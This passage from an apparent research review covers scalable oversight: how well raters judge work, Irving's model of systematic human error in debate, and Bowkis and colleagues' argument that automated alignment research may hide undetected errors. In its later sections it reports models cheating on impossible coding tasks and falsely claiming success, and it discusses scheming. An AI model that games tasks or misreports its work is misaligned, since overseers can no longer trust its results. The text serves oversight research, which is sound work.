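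In the DeepMind study, the AI rater did ten points better than human raters on the sentences where the AI was more confident, but eleven points worse on the other 280. A developer who tested both kinds of rater only on the first group might use the AI rater for everything. Because difficulty affects people and models differently, a test on easy items can rank raters in the wrong order.

General tests of reasoning don't seem to predict accuracy well either. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues also gave people four such tests. Accuracy on the main task correlated with scores on the number test at 0.25 and on the logic test at 0.15. It did not correlate significantly with scores on the other two. But the main task had only four questions per person, so each person's score is very noisy. If people's true accuracies typically differed by ten percentage points, even a test that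 measured them perfectly would correlate with those scores at only about 0.4.

Gold items can be more informative if they record what the fault is, not just whether there is one. A rater may reject a flawed proof because it looks untidy, which counts as a hit, but the same habit won't catch a flawed proof that looks tidy. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore counts "right-reason hits", in which the rater names the requirement that the work violated. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most of them with an expert's note on where or why a flawed solution goes wrong. One part contains arguments that reach the right verdict on whether a program is correct, but for a mistaken reason.

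Items with known errors are hard to produce. Of the 319 medical solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, only 222 belong to questions that experts confirmed to be unambiguous and ready to use. Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model still makes after training has removed the ones raters catch.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test that come closer to uncheckable work. In one, non-experts judge work that only experts can check. In the other, AI agents tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Both tests show whether competence carries over from work the rater can check to work that only someone else can check. Nobody can directly measure whether it carries over to work that no one can check, so developers would have to infer this from a trend across increasingly hard items or from a theory of why raters fail.

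### Human error in debate

Debate is a proposed method for judging work that is too complex for a person to check as a whole. Two AI systems argue about a claim and break it into smaller and smaller questions, until a person can answer one of them. The method depends on the person answering that question correctly.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what happens when they don't. Irving, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, models the human judge as a function

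$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

which assigns to each question in $X$ a probability distribution over the answers in $Y$. As with repeated ratings, asking again averages out random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. If the judge always gets some questions wrong, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Irving assumes only that $H$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. Nobody knows which questions these are, so they can't easily be avoided.

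Irving then changes the rules of debate to allow for the worst case. Alice argues that the claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may change the human's answers however he likes for up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$. If Alice's argument depends on every one of ten human answers, Bob wins by changing one. Alice can win only with an argument that survives every permitted set of errors, for example because several separate lines of evidence support it. This holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is less sure about realistic ones.

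The choice of $\mu$ matters a great deal. If it describes the questions that people normally receive, a judge might get only 1% of them wrong, but skilled debaters might ask strange questions that all fall within that 1%. It could instead describe the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can observe those, but they have less reason to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

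In practice, Bob also can't list a decision for every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether to replace the answer to a given question, and a random sample from $\mu$ shows whether Cliff replaces answers too often. But Cliff would have to anticipate much of the debate, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid that.

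In a comment, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers to compare the human answers with. Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive, because the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could replace every answer that matters.

Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. Developers could sometimes compare ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams that have more time, though this requires knowing $\mu$ and would not reveal mistakes that the experts share. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. This method, which Irving admits "isn't amazing", finds the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, but doesn't show that people's actual error rate is lower.

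Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single bound is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or judging something too difficult for them, and many of those mistakes are close to random. Manipulation and flattery can push their judgments in a particular direction. Irving's bound covers both kinds of error because it assumes the worst case, but using it may mean rejecting sound arguments that a more detailed model of the judge would accept.

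### Undetected errors in automated alignment research

Some researchers hope that AI agents will do much of the research needed to make later, more capable AI systems safe. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. People deploy the next generation if the estimate is low enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

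One argument starts from the fact that developers can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm if given the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Human judgement is unreliable on such questions, so agents that learn from human approval will make mistakes that people tend not to notice.

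People also make undetected mistakes in their own research, but the paper gives several reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. They can also produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar to follow.

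Copies of one model are also likely to make correlated errors, since they share the same training. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that is three times as likely if the new model is not scheming as if it is, and that the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case the results would look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even though every paper's results are reported accurately. Modeling dependence between pairs of raters would not always solve this, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

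The paper cites developers' own tests on hard tasks as evidence that models already make such mistakes. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but they don't show how many errors go undetected, because they include only the cases the developers detected.

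Carlsmith had made a more optimistic case a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), arguing that much alignment research is experimental and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science tends to correct itself, as when physicists abandoned the idea of an invisible ether that carries light. But that took decades of further experiments, and a mistaken safety estimate could lead to a dangerous deployment before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, similarly argues that researchers who want a more capable model can train it and measure the result, whereas some safety questions are "unsafe to verify". The disagreement is therefore about how many of the important questions experiments can settle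 before deployment.

Another reply is that agents trained on many checkable tasks will also become good at tasks that can't be checked. For example, models already write well, although no program can check good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognize good writing and reward it directly, so this success is weak evidence about tasks where human approval is a poor guide. Splitting a safety estimate into smaller questions, as in debate, helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole. Someone must also combine the answers without treating correlated evidence as independent.

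In a proposed experiment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team searches for them with AI help. This would show what share of the errors reviewers find, for each kind of error and each method of review. Researchers could test for correlated errors by asking agents to predict sets of related events whose outcomes later become known.
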